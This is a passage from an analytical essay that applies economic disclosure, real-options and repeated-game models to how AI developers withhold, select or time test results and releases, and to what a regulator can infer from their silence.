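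| Chance of having results (q) | Cutoff (c) | Silent developers | Silent developers hiding results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 | 9 |

As q approaches 1, the cutoff falls to 0 and full unravelling returns, but slowly. Even when nine in ten developers have results, those developers still hide roughly the worst quarter of their results. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of developers hiding results stays about the same, but their share of the silent developers rises from under a third to over two thirds.

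This hurts developers that really have no results. At q = 0.9 the regulator's estimate for a silent developer is 0.24, although an untested system is worth 0.5 on average. Such a developer has a strong reason to test privately, because it can then publish a good result or stay silent about a bad one, which raises the regulator's estimate to 0.53 on average.

*Ignorance* here can also mean that a test gave no clear answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces high quality but says nothing about low quality, so buyers cannot tell whether his silence means low quality or an inconclusive test. AI developers may often get inconclusive results too, because when a model fails at a dangerous task, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have drawn it out.

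If a regulator knows which tests a developer has run, and that they gave clear results, then q is 1 for those tests and the developer can no longer pretend not to know the results. A list of completed tests, even without the results, could therefore be enough to make the developer disclose them. A developer might respond by not running the tests it fears, so the regulator would also need to know which tests are missing from the list. Even complete unravelling would reveal only the developer's test results, and a developer may test badly on purpose.

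### Choosing among many results

A developer that tests several versions of a model can publish the result it likes best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies could privately test several versions on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and publish only the one with the highest score. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. On the usual rating scale, a 50-point lead means people prefer the higher-ranked model about 57% of the time. In another simulation, a company with generally weaker models ranks above its rival by testing many versions and publishing the best, while the rival submits only one.

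The 50-point gain comes from a simulation, so it doesn't show how much any real company gained. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that, in practice, only a few preferred companies were allowed to test many versions and pick the best. If so, the other users of the ranking were in the same position as Dye's investors, because they could not see how many results a company had left out.

If differences between results are pure luck and each result is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a single result averages 0.5, the best of three averages 0.75, and the best of 20 averages about 0.95. A published 0.95 is therefore impressive if the developer ran one test, but about what luck alone would produce if it ran 20. An observer who knows the number of tests can correct for the developer publishing only its best result.

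Milgrom studies a related case, where the buyer can take in only some of the seller's many observations. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A regulator with a small staff and a report several hundred pages long may have to make the same assumption when reading it.

Companies on Chatbot Arena wanted their models to look strong, so they selected which scores to publish. A selected score is partly luck, which weakens even the claim that a published score proves a minimum level of capability. A regulator should therefore prefer a fresh test of the released system. A developer that wanted to look harmless could also select its scores, by testing 20 versions for a dangerous capability and publishing the least alarming result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* offers no evidence that anyone has done this.

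### When publishing is costly

Publishing a test result may help competitors or attackers, and a test that outsiders can trust takes money and time. Smith presents a model by Verrecchia (1983) in which the informed party always has information but must pay a fixed cost k to disclose it. With x uniform from 0 to 1 as before, developers below a cutoff T stay silent, and their average x is T/2. A developer at the cutoff is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when T − k = T/2, so the cutoff is 2k. Developers hide results below 0.2 if the cost is 0.1 and below 0.6 if it is 0.3, and nobody publishes if it is 0.5 or more.

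Costs raise the cutoff above the level that ignorance alone produces. With q at 0.9, a cost of 0.1 raises it from 0.24 to 0.35.

Smith points out that developers in this model would be better off if they could commit never to disclose. Disclosure changes which developers get high estimates, but not the average estimate. When disclosure costs 0.1, 80 of every 100 developers disclose, and the average estimate remains 0.5. Spending averages 0.08 across all 100. If the industry agreed not to disclose, it would save this money, but the regulator would learn nothing.

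Smith mentions the common criticism that the model's disclosure cost does not depend on what is disclosed. For dangerous capabilities it probably should, because a detailed account of how an AI model broke into a network is much more useful to criminals than an account of how it failed. Security is therefore a better excuse for withholding alarming results than reassuring ones, so a regulator given that excuse should not be reassured. Developers could also reduce the cost by showing the results to the regulator in confidence.

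Which of the two models fits depends on what outsiders know. Smith suggests that when managers clearly have information, disclosure costs are the likelier reason for their silence, and that Dye's model suits cases such as drug trials, whose results arrive at unknown times. Large AI companies almost certainly test their main models for well-known dangers, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their silence about those dangers. Ignorance is more plausible for a small company, or for a danger that testers have only begun to study.

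Smith notes that managers often publish bad news in earnings forecasts, which neither model explains. He suggests they may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits if they stay silent. An AI developer may publish an alarming result for the same reasons, so a regulator should not infer from its publication that the developer has held nothing back.

### Do people distrust silence enough?

Unravelling also requires an observer who draws the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game between a sender, who has private information and may disclose it, and a receiver, who must act on what the sender discloses. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate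 on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence.

The experiment supports the theory's account of senders but not of receivers. A regulator has more time and expertise than a participant in a laboratory game, but it also faces a harder problem and seldom gets feedback on systems that a developer never releases.

Dye's model can be used to estimate how wrong a regulator would be if it were not sceptical enough. If the regulator reads silence as an average result of 0.5, and developers know this, they will hide every result below 0.5. The regulator's error then grows with the share of developers that have results. If half have results, the true average among the silent developers is 0.42, so the error is small. If nine in ten have results, the true average is 0.30, and 45 developers in 100 are hiding something, compared with 22 when the regulator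 is properly sceptical. If all of them have results, the true average is 0.25.

### Good news for whom?

News that an AI system is very capable may please the developer's investors but alarm its regulator, so the developer cannot simply publish whatever is "good". Accountants have studied a similar conflict, in which good news raises a firm's share price but also attracts competitors. In a model by Wagenhofer (1990), summarised by Smith, better news makes another party more likely to do something that harms the firm, and in some equilibria the firm discloses only moderate news. An AI developer might likewise publicise good results but not spectacular ones.

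Smith also describes a model by Darrough and Stoughton (1990) in which a firm's disclosures depend on what its potential competitor already believes. The firm has little to lose by announcing good news if the competitor will probably enter the market anyway, but it may keep quiet if the competitor would otherwise stay out.

Suppose a regulator takes the competitor's place and, with invented numbers, that investors value a developer at 20 if they know it is strong, at 10 if they know it is ordinary, and at the probability-weighted average if they don't know. The regulator restricts a developer if it thinks the probability that the developer is strong is above one half, and the restriction costs the developer 8. A strong developer can prove that it is strong, but an ordinary one can't prove that it is ordinary. A strong developer that proves its strength is therefore restricted and gets 20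 − 8, or 12.

At a prior of 0.3, a silent developer is worth 13 to investors and the regulator leaves it alone, so a strong developer will stay silent if everyone else does. At a prior of 0.6, a silent developer is worth 16, but the restriction reduces that to 8. A strong developer then does better by announcing its strength, which gets it 12, so general silence cannot last. A burst of impressive demonstrations may therefore mean that developers expect strict treatment whatever they do, even if their systems have not improved.

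## What the timing of releases reveals

After a regulator hears of a new system, weeks usually pass without a release, and at first the regulator cannot tell whether the developer is holding the system back or making ordinary preparations. Each week without a release slightly changes the odds that the developer is of one type rather than the other, because one type may be more likely to have released by then. When the developer does release the system, the date is further evidence, beyond what outsiders can learn by testing it.

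### How belief moves while nothing happens

Imagine that each type of developer releases at a constant monthly rate, a for strong developers and b for ordinary ones. Under a constant rate, a developer that has already waited a year is as likely to release tomorrow as one that has just started. The probability that a strong developer has released nothing after t months is e^(−at), where e is about 2.718, and for an ordinary developer it is e^(−bt). If the prior is p, Bayes' rule gives

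P(strong | no release for t months) = p e^(−at) / (p e^(−at) + (1 − p) e^(−bt)).

In an invented example, a regulator starts with a 0.3 probability that a developer is strong. Strong developers release at a rate of 0.1 per month and ordinary ones at 0.3, so strong developers wait ten months on average and ordinary ones a little over three. After six months, 55% of strong developers and 17% of ordinary ones still have not released, so the regulator's probability that a developer who has not released is strong rises to 0.59. If the rates were swapped, it would fall to 0.11.

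| Months | Strong slower, still no release | Strong slower, release now | Strong faster, still no release | Strong faster, release now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

When strong developers are slower to release than ordinary ones, the regulator's belief that a developer is strong rises while it waits and always falls when the developer releases. But a release after a year still leaves that belief at 0.61, twice the prior, because most ordinary developers would have released long before.

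The posteriors still average to the prior. At the start of the first case, releases arrive at a rate of 0.24 a month and a release would lower the belief by 0.175, so silence raises it by 0.24 × 0.175 = 0.042 a month. A week without a release is weak evidence because a release that week was unlikely anyway.

As with a single hold, the direction of the inference depends on the motive the regulator assumes. Two officials could watch the same six months of silence, calculate correctly, and reach probabilities of 0.59 and 0.11. An official who thought the two explanations equally likely would stay at 0.3 however long the silence lasted.

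The regulator also needs to know when the developer finished the system. If that was two months ago instead of six, the regulator's belief in the first case should be 0.39 instead of 0.59. The release date can be unclear too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when access through the developer's servers starts, when its weights (the numbers that define a trained model) are published, and when a particular user can run it. When Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, access through its servers began at once, but the weights followed eleven days later. A developer worried about misuse may be much more reluctant to release weights than to offer access through its servers, because it can switch off the servers but cannot recall copies of the weights.

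Constant rates are a convenience, and a developer's reasons for silence may change as time passes. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, study two firms that race to complete a research project in two stages. Nobody knows whether the first stage is solvable. If it is, each firm solves it at a rate H. While both firms would announce a success immediately, the probability that the stage is solvable falls from its starting value α to

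α e^(−2Ht) / (α e^(−2Ht) + 1 − α).

This is the formula above, with a rate of 2H if the stage is solvable, because two firms are trying, and zero if it is not.

In the equilibrium Song and Zhao find, a firm announces an early success but hides a later one, hoping its discouraged rival will soon quit. Once firms start hiding successes, a firm that hears nothing can infer only that its rival has not finished the second stage, so its belief falls more slowly. Suppose that α is 0.5, that firms solve the first stage at a monthly rate of 0.1 and the second at 0.05, and that they start hiding successes after six months. The belief falls to 0.23 by the sixth month and to 0.13 by the twelfth, compared with 0.08 if they had kept announcing.

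Such a change can even reverse what a regulator should infer from silence. Suppose strong developers release at a rate of 0.3 per month for six months and never afterwards, perhaps because they come to value internal use more, while ordinary developers release at 0.1 per month throughout. If the regulator initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to a developer being strong, that probability falls to 0.11 after six months without a release, then climbs back to 0.3 after eighteen months and keeps rising if the silence continues.

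### Release as an option

The release rates describe when developers act but not why. Economists use the term *real option* for a decision that one can postpone but not easily undo. For example, a company with the right to drill an oil well may wait for a higher oil price, but it can no longer wait once it drills. An AI developer can similarly wait for more test results, cheaper computing power or better market conditions.

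*Real options signaling games with applications to corporate finance* (Grenadier and Malenko, 2011) adds outsiders who do not know how good the project is. The decision-maker receives a share of the project's value and gains or loses from what outsiders believe about it. A better project is worth starting sooner. For example, a company will drill a richer well at a lower oil price. Outsiders therefore treat early action as a sign of quality, so a decision-maker who wants them to think highly of the project acts too early, and one who wants them to think poorly of it acts too late.

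The early movers in their examples are managers who want to raise the share price and young venture capital firms that want to impress investors. The late movers are managers who plan to divert some of a project's cash, and a firm that wants to keep a competitor out of a promising market. The firm's case is the closest to that of a developer that hides its strength from a regulator. If the firm launches its product early, the competitor learns that the market is valuable and enters sooner.

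Outsiders in these equilibria allow for the distortion and correctly infer each type from the date it acts. Even so, every type except the most extreme acts at a different time than it would if outsiders already knew its type. Grenadier and Malenko concentrate on separating equilibria, so their paper does not show that timing always fully reveals the type.

An invented example shows the effect of different audiences. A strong developer's ideal release date is month 2, and an ordinary developer's is month 6. Either loses 1 for each month it releases before or after its ideal date. Investors pay a bonus of 5 to a developer they believe is strong. If the regulator believes a developer is strong, it imposes a restriction that makes the developer lose 7.

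| Who reacts to the date | Strong developer releases | Ordinary developer releases |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 2 | Month 6 |
| Investors | Month 1 | Month 6 |
| Regulator | Month 2 | Month 9 |
| Both | Month 2 | Month 6 |

If only investors react, an ordinary developer would release in month 2 to pass for strong, since this costs 4 and gains 5. A strong developer therefore has to release in month 1, where imitation would cost 5 and is no longer worthwhile. If only the regulator reacts, a strong developer would wait until month 6 to pass for ordinary, since waiting costs 4 and saves 7. The ordinary developer then has to delay until month 9 to distinguish itself, so the harmless developer bears the cost of the regulator's suspicion. If both react, a strong developer would save a net 2 by passing for ordinary, less than the 4 that the delay costs. Neither type then has to change its timing,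 and the regulator can tell them apart by release date.

This example assumes that strong systems are ready for release sooner. Suppose instead that they need longer safety testing, so that month 6 suits strong developers and month 2 suits ordinary ones. A regulator that treats delay as a sign of strength then gives strong developers a reason to cut their testing short. An ordinary developer cannot distinguish itself by releasing earlier, because a strong one that copied even a month 0 release would lose only 6 and avoid a loss of 7 from the restriction. The ordinary developer could distinguish itself by waiting until month 13, but it would then lose 11, more than it would lose from the restriction. No separating equilibrium exists in that case, and the regulator's suspicion of delay leads strong developers to release dangerous systems with less testing.

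### A model of quiet spells and upgrades

AI companies often release nothing for a while, issue a series of small updates, and occasionally launch something new. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) explains this pattern with a model of a firm that can make two kinds of upgrade. A *patch*, such as a small adjustment to a model, is cheap and easy to undo. A *pivot*, such as a new base model, is costly and hard to undo. The firm privately observes its *private state*, a number that represents its technical or reputational position and moves partly at random. The firm waits while this state is between two limits, patches when it falls to the lower limit, and pivots when it rises to the upper limit. Each kind of upgrade moves the state to its own target.

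Outsiders learn about the private state from publications, such as test results and release notes, which report it with random error. If outsiders estimate the state at 4 and a publication as reliable as their estimate reports 6, their new estimate is 5. The firm chooses the average rate at which publications appear, called the *publication clock*, and outsiders can see this rate. Between publications, outsiders' estimate moves along a predictable path.

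Buhai's model has a buyer rather than a regulator, and the buyer adopts the product once the public estimate reaches a cutoff. Just below the cutoff, the firm stops publishing, because the estimate is already rising and a bad result could delay the sale. A developer close to the point at which a regulator would intervene might publish instead. If silence would soon lead the regulator to intervene anyway, the developer has little to lose, and a reassuring result could postpone the intervention.

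Outsiders also cannot see the upgrades and can infer them only from later publications. The model therefore fits a company that quietly improves a system for its own staff better than one that launches a product in public. It covers what publications reveal after an upgrade, but not what a regulator should infer from seeing the upgrade itself.

The firm in Buhai's model announces in advance the conditions under which it will stop the clock. While the clock is stopped, nobody expects a publication, so observers learn nothing from not seeing one. In the waiting-time formula, this means setting the rates of both types to zero, which leaves the belief unchanged. Similarly, if a company always stays silent for the month before a launch, each further day of silence within that month reveals nothing more.

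The start of an announced silence can still be informative. In one version of the model, the firm stops the clock when its private state is close to one of the two limits, and Buhai acknowledges that outsiders who see it stop can infer this. He argues that narrowing the range of states in which the clock stops can make the effect on beliefs arbitrarily small. But when a firm does enter a narrower range, which happens less often, outsiders learn its state more exactly. A regulator could treat the start of such a silence as a sign that an upgrade may be near, without concluding that the upgraded system will be dangerous.

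Buhai predicts that in the months before a major release, a firm will publish less often and its results will vary less, and that both measures will jump at the release. He measures the drop in publications by comparing the three months before the release with the firm's usual rate. If a firm normally publishes ten items a month and publishes eight, five and two in those three months, the average drop is 50%. A steady or rising number of publications before a release, after allowing for differences between firms and times of year, would count against the theory.

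The paper describes how to test this and other predictions but leaves the data collection and estimation to later work, so it provides no evidence that the dip exists. If researchers find one, it may occur simply because staff who are preparing a launch have less time to write reports. Buhai also leaves for later the case in which outsiders must infer the publication rate, as a regulator must when a company has announced no rule.

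### Fresh evidence and old evidence

Test results go out of date as developers improve their systems, so a regulator needs to know when a developer obtained a result as well as when it published it. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, study a sender who privately obtains one piece of evidence at a random date. The evidence shows whether a condition was good or bad on that date, but the condition may change later. The sender always wants the receiver to believe that the condition is good. It cannot forge the evidence, but it can disclose it at any time or never. The paper compares evidence with and without a verifiable date.

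Suppose an AI developer's systems gain a dangerous capability at a monthly rate of 0.1 and never lose it. Given a clean test, the probability that they still lack it is 1 on the day of the test, 0.55 after six months and 0.30 after a year. A regulator who doesn't know the date of the test can't tell which of these probabilities applies.

When evidence is dated, the sender discloses good evidence immediately, because waiting can't hide its age and leaves the receiver less optimistic in the meantime. If the evidence is undated, the sender may prefer to hold it and present it later as new. Kolb and Zhou show that if the receiver starts out optimistic enough and the sender is patient enough, the receiver must come to suspect that the sender is holding old good evidence.

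They describe three phases of disclosure when a bad condition is permanent. During *stockpiling*, a sender with good evidence discloses nothing. During *purging*, the sender discloses old evidence at random times, eventually at a rising rate, until none is left. During *transparency*, the sender discloses any new good evidence immediately. The stock has to run down gradually because, if all senders disclosed on the same day, one that waited a moment longer could pass its evidence off as newer. With many developers in this position, a regulator might hear nothing for months and then receive a run of clean results, many of them old.

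Bad evidence follows a different pattern, because the sender wants it to look old. If the evidence is dated, the sender waits until it is old enough that disclosing it no longer lowers the receiver's belief. A developer that found in January that its system could exploit a software flaw might say so in June, after most users have fixed the flaw. If the evidence is undated, the receiver may mistake it for new evidence. Kolb and Zhou construct an equilibrium in which an impatient sender discloses bad evidence only in isolated bursts, separated by long gaps in which undisclosed evidence can age.

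Dating the evidence helps the receiver in both cases, but it does not make the sender disclose bad news promptly. If a bad condition is permanent, the sender never discloses bad evidence, whether or not it is dated. Dangerous capabilities often resemble this case because they tend to last. A regulator should therefore expect developers to disclose reassuring results sooner when evidence is dated, but should not count on dates to make them disclose alarming ones.

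The most useful date is the one on which the developer first found the capability. The regulator can use it as the starting point for the waiting-time formula, and to distinguish a company that found something alarming yesterday from one that has kept quiet about it for a year. But the date on a test report shows only when someone ran that test. In Kolb and Zhou's model the sender obtains evidence only once, whereas a developer can repeat an old test and get a genuine new date. The regulator would also need the earlier records to establish when the developer first found the capability.

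### Why one release can trigger another

Developers also time their disclosures based on what others disclose. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, study a firm whose investors do not know whether it has learned anything, as in Dye's model. The firm can disclose its information before or after related public news arrives. Because it cannot retract a disclosure, it may want to wait for the news.

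The reassurance scores from 0 to 1 used earlier for safety tests can illustrate this. A developer has a result of 0.52, and the regulator's estimate for a silent developer is 0.50. A rival is about to publish tests of a similar system, which are equally likely to move that estimate to 0.60 or 0.40. If the developer publishes now, it gets 0.52, and suppose that the rival's news will not change this. If it waits, it can stay silent after good news and get 0.60, or publish after bad news and still get 0.52. The average is 0.56, so it waits, even though it would gain by publishing today if no news were coming. (A regulator that expected this behaviour would also adjust its estimate for silent developers, which the example leaves out.)

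As a result, firms may disclose nothing for a while before the public news. If the news is bad enough, several may then disclose immediately, because staying silent now hurts all of them more, whereas good news slows disclosure. Acharya's own summary of the paper cites evidence that companies in the same industry tend to issue earnings warnings together and speed them up in poor market conditions, while good news does not cluster this way. In the theory, disclosures cluster only when firms can disclose before the public news arrives.

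What counts as bad news for an AI developer depends on whether the audience is investors or the regulator. A rival's unexpectedly capable model may make investors think that a silent company has fallen behind. A rival's report of a dangerous capability may make the regulator more suspicious of every developer with a similar system. In both cases, a developer that had kept a middling result quiet now has a reason to publish it.

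Competition for customers can also cause releases to cluster. Watanabe's *Real Options and Signaling in Strategic Investment Games* models a firm that privately knows demand is high and enters a market early. Its entry reveals the high demand to a competitor, which then enters sooner too. In this model, good news about the market triggers the early entries, so a cluster of releases does not by itself show which mechanism caused it.

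When five developers release systems within a fortnight, four of them may be responding to the first, so a regulator should not treat the releases as independent observations. Their systems may also have been ready earlier. A company that publishes a long test report two days after a rival's launch almost certainly had the results before that launch, and the regulator can ask when it got them.

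## Whether the truth comes out in the end

A regulator that follows a developer for years sees many releases, delays and silences, and each one shifts its belief about what the developer knows a little. As long as the developer's type does not change, probability theory guarantees that this belief will eventually settle down. Whether it settles on the truth depends on how the developer behaves.

### Beliefs that settle and beliefs that are right

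Because posteriors average to the prior, a regulator's belief today is its best forecast of its belief tomorrow. Mathematicians call such a sequence of beliefs a *martingale*, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, proves a limit on how much the belief can move along the way. If the prior is p, the expected sum of the squared changes in belief is at most p(1 − p), however many observations the regulator makes. For a prior of 0.3, the limit is 0.21. A change of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so the regulator should expect at most 21 changes of that size or larger in all its dealings with the developer.

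The regulator's belief can settle without reaching the truth, though. If strong and ordinary developers both release every system, a belief that starts at 0.3 is still 0.3 after a thousand releases. The belief is certain to approach 0 or 1 only if the two types keep acting differently and the difference does not shrink toward zero.

A regulator that has the right probabilities for each type of developer's release decisions will not end up certain of something false, but it may stay unsure permanently. If a developer is ordinary and the regulator starts with a 0.3 probability that it isn't, the chance that this probability ever reaches 0.95 is at most 0.023.

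### How long learning takes

If the release probabilities used earlier stay fixed at 0.8 for a strong developer and 0.4 for an ordinary one, the calculation is easiest in odds. A prior of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7 that the developer is strong. Each release doubles the odds, because a strong developer is twice as likely to release. Each hold divides them by three, because the probability of a hold is 0.2 for a strong developer and 0.6 for an ordinary one.

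To reach a belief of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, the regulator needs the odds to grow by a factor of about 44. A strong developer releases in eight decisions out of ten on average, so ten decisions multiply the odds by 2⁸/3², or about 28. The general calculation uses logarithms:

ln(44.3) / (0.8 ln 2 − 0.2 ln 3) = 3.79 / 0.335 ≈ 11.3.

With average evidence, the regulator needs about eleven decisions, which would take almost three years assuming a company makes four major release decisions a year. An ordinary developer needs five or six decisions to lower the regulator's belief from 0.3 to 0.05.

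These times depend heavily on how differently strong and ordinary developers behave. If strong developers release with probability 0.6 and ordinary ones with probability 0.5, the regulator needs about 190 decisions to reach 0.95, which takes about 47 years at four decisions a year.

### A secret that never comes out

The calculation above assumed that developers do not change their behaviour to protect their information. In the 1960s the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied players who do. In their model, which Renault's survey sets out, chance picks one of two games, and only one player, the *informed* player, learns which. The two players then play that game repeatedly. They move simultaneously and see each other's moves after each round, but the uninformed player does not see the payoffs. One player's gain is the other's loss, and both care only about their long-run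 average payoff.

The next example uses Renault's payoffs, with a story about AI added here. Each month, a regulator sends its one team of inspectors to check either the developer's releases or the systems the developer is holding back. A strong developer gains 1 from a release that isn't inspected, and an ordinary developer gains 1 from a hold that isn't inspected.

| Developer's type and action | Regulator inspects held systems | Regulator inspects releases |
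|---|---|---|
| Strong, releases | 1 | 0 |
| Strong, holds | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, releases | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, holds | 0 | 1 |

A developer that releases if it is strong and holds if it is ordinary does as well as possible in the first month. But the regulator learns the developer's type from that choice, so from the second month the inspectors go to the right place and the developer gets nothing.

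Suppose instead that the developer ignores what it knows and, whichever type it is, releases with probability x. With a belief of p that it is strong, its average gain is px if the regulator inspects held systems and (1 − p)(1 − x) if the regulator inspects releases. The developer does best to make these equal by choosing x = 1 − p, which secures p(1 − p) every month. At a prior of 0.3, both types release 70% of the time and the average gain is 0.21. (The formula matches the limit on belief changes only by coincidence.)

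The developer would not do better by revealing a little. By acting somewhat differently as one type than as the other, it can create any posteriors that average to the prior. For example, it could move the regulator's belief from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability. It would then gain 0.09 or 0.25 a month, an average of 0.17, which is less than the 0.21 it gains by revealing nothing. Because p(1 − p) is concave, any spreading of beliefs lowers the average. Aumann and Maschler proved that the most the informed player can secure in the long run is the best average obtainable by spreading beliefs in this way and then revealing nothing more. Here the best choice is not to spread them at all, so the regulator's belief stays at 0.3 forever. The regulator knows the developer's strategy and follows Bayes' rule, but it can learn nothing from the developer's conduct.

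With the signs reversed, the developer does better to reveal its type than to hide it. Suppose a strong developer loses 1 when the regulator inspects its release, an ordinary developer loses 1 when the regulator inspects its held system, and every other payoff is zero. A developer that hid its type would lose p(1 − p) a month on average. A strong developer that always holds and an ordinary one that always releases lose nothing. The regulator learns the developer's type after one month but cannot use that knowledge to impose a loss, so the developer has no reason to keep it secret.

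Renault also gives an example in which the informed player does best to reveal half the story. The informed player chooses a row and the other player a column:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State a, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State b, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State b, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Both states are equally likely at the start. If the informed player reveals the state, the opponent chooses Middle in state a or Left in state b, and the payoff is 0. If the informed player reveals nothing, the opponent chooses Right, and the average payoff is again 0. The informed player's best plan is to pick a row once and keep to it, choosing the top row with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. The probability the opponent assigns to state a then moves to 3/4 or 1/4 after one round and never changes again, so the opponent never learns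 the state for certain. When that probability is 3/4, the top row yields an average payoff of at least 1 against any column, and by symmetry so does the bottom row when it is 1/4.

These results depend more on the developer's patience than on the regulator's. In the inspection game, a developer that expects only one month of dealings can secure 0.3 by using its information, compared with 0.21 a month over the long run. A developer that expects to be sold soon, or to lose its lead, therefore has more reason to act on what it knows and so reveal it. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, finds that Aumann and Maschler's formula still holds when the uninformed side is a series of short-lived players, such as officials who change every few years, provided that each sees all past moves. If they see past moves imperfectly, the informed player can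 sometimes do better.

The players may also care about something other than an average, such as whether disasters keep happening. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extend the model to payoffs that depend only on the distant future. They show that the informed player can still guarantee the amount the formula gives, but they also construct a game in which the uninformed player cannot stop the informed player from getting more.

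### When interests partly agree

Developers and regulators share some interests, since neither wants a disaster. Renault describes an agreement for such cases called a *joint plan*. The informed player sends a message through its early moves, and both players then follow a course of action that depends on the message. If either deviates, the other punishes it. The plan is an equilibrium if no type of informed player would gain by sending another type's message, and if each side gets at least what it could secure in a conflict. Simon and colleagues proved in 1995 that such an equilibrium always exists when one side is informed and moves are visible, although the message may reveal all, some or none of what the informed player knows.

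In an invented example, close supervision includes government help against theft of the model. A strong developer values this help, so its payoff is 3 from close supervision and 1 from light supervision. An ordinary developer's payoff is 1 from close supervision and 3 from light. The regulator wants to supervise strong developers closely and ordinary ones lightly. Both types can then tell the truth in the first month, because lying would lower either one's payoff by 2. If the strong developer's payoff from light supervision were 4 instead, it would claim to be ordinary, and the regulator could no longer tell the two types apart. A regulator that can make close supervision worth having is therefore in a much better position to learn the truth than one that can only make it burdensome.

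According to *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, patient players can get approximately any equilibrium payoff from equilibria in which the informed player, here the developer, reveals information only a finite number of times. A developer's early choices may therefore reveal everything a regulator will ever learn from its conduct, even after years of observation.

### When pretending wears thin

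A theorem about reputation supports the opposite conclusion. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) considers a long-lived player that may be one of two types. The *commitment* type always acts in the same way, while the *normal* type does whatever benefits it most and may pretend to be the commitment type. The player's opponents see only noisy signals of its actions. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, they eventually learn that a normal player is normal.

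Their leading example translates readily to AI, although the translation is not theirs. Let the ordinary developer be the commitment type. It never uses a dangerous capability inside the company, because it has none. A strong developer can refrain from using its capability or use it quietly, with these monthly payoffs:

| Strong developer | Light supervision | Close supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Refrains | 2 | 0 |
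| Uses the capability | 3 | 1 |

The regulator prefers light supervision if it thinks the developer is more likely than not to refrain. Whatever the regulator does, a strong developer gains 1 this month by using the capability, but it also gains 2 from light supervision, so it would like to pass for ordinary. The public sees signs of trouble, such as a leak or an unexplained incident, with probability 0.1 in a month when the developer refrains and 0.4 in a month when it does not. (These two probabilities are invented.)

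If the regulator were sure that a strong developer would refrain this month, both types would produce signs of trouble equally often, so those signs would not change the regulator's belief. If its future treatment of the developer depends only on that belief, a strong developer could then use its capability without consequences, and it would. The regulator can therefore never be sure that a strong developer will refrain. Since a strong developer must sometimes use its capability, the signs remain informative and the belief moves towards the truth. Cripps and colleagues prove the result without assuming that treatment depends only on the belief. They argue that a belief can stay between 0 and 1 only if the two types end up acting alike in the regulator's eyes, and that a strong developer would then profit by no longer acting like an ordinary one.

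Noise in the regulator's evidence is essential for the truth to come out. If the regulator saw every use of the capability, a single lapse would expose the developer and bring close supervision. A patient developer could then keep its reputation forever by never lapsing. With noise, a single lapse does little harm to its reputation. Suppose the regulator is 95% sure that the developer is ordinary and expects a strong one to lapse in one month out of ten. After a month with signs of trouble, its belief that the developer is strong rises only from 0.05 to 0.064. The developer can therefore lapse many times before the accumulated evidence exposes it.

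The truth may take a very long time to come out. If the strong developer in this example kept lapsing in one month out of ten, the regulator would need more than a century of average evidence to move its belief from 0.05 to 0.95. Earlier work had shown that a patient player can profit from a false reputation for a long period. Cripps and colleagues accept this, and their result concerns only what happens after that period.

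Several of the theorem's conditions are doubtful for AI releases:

| Condition | Release decisions by AI developers |
|---|---|
| Every signal can follow every action | Plausible for leaks about internal use, but a public release is visible to everyone |
| With enough signals, an observer can tell the actions apart | Fails when a held system leaves no public trace |
| The commitment type acts the same way whatever happens | Doubtful, since ordinary developers also adapt to the regulator |
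| The regulator has one best response to that behaviour, and a strong developer would then gain by acting differently | Fails when both types want to do the same thing anyway |
| The type is fixed and play never ends | Fails, because capability changes and major decisions are few |

Releases are visible, but Cripps and colleagues note that their theorem also covers fully visible actions if the commitment type chooses among them at random. This is roughly the situation when a regulator expects ordinary developers to release 40% of the time, because no single release or hold reveals that a developer is strong.

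The condition on incentives is more serious. Pretending becomes less convincing over time only if it lowers the developer's payoff. In the earlier game with one release decision, both types released at a prior of 0.3. If they play that game every year, the strong developer earns 10 each time and never has a reason to change, so the regulator's belief stays at 0.3.

The theorem also holds in some more complicated cases. Cripps and colleagues extend it, under further conditions, to a long-lived opponent. Their *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004) covers the case in which the informed player cannot tell what its opponents believe, which is normal for a company whose regulator keeps its files confidential.

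### Knowledge that the regulator cannot use

A regulator that learns the truth may still be unable to benefit from it. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who each choose an algorithm to make all their moves in a long repeated game. One player knows exactly which game it is, and the other has only a partly reliable clue. Each player's payoff is compared with what it could get if it knew the game and announced its strategy first, and the other player then chose the response that was best for itself.

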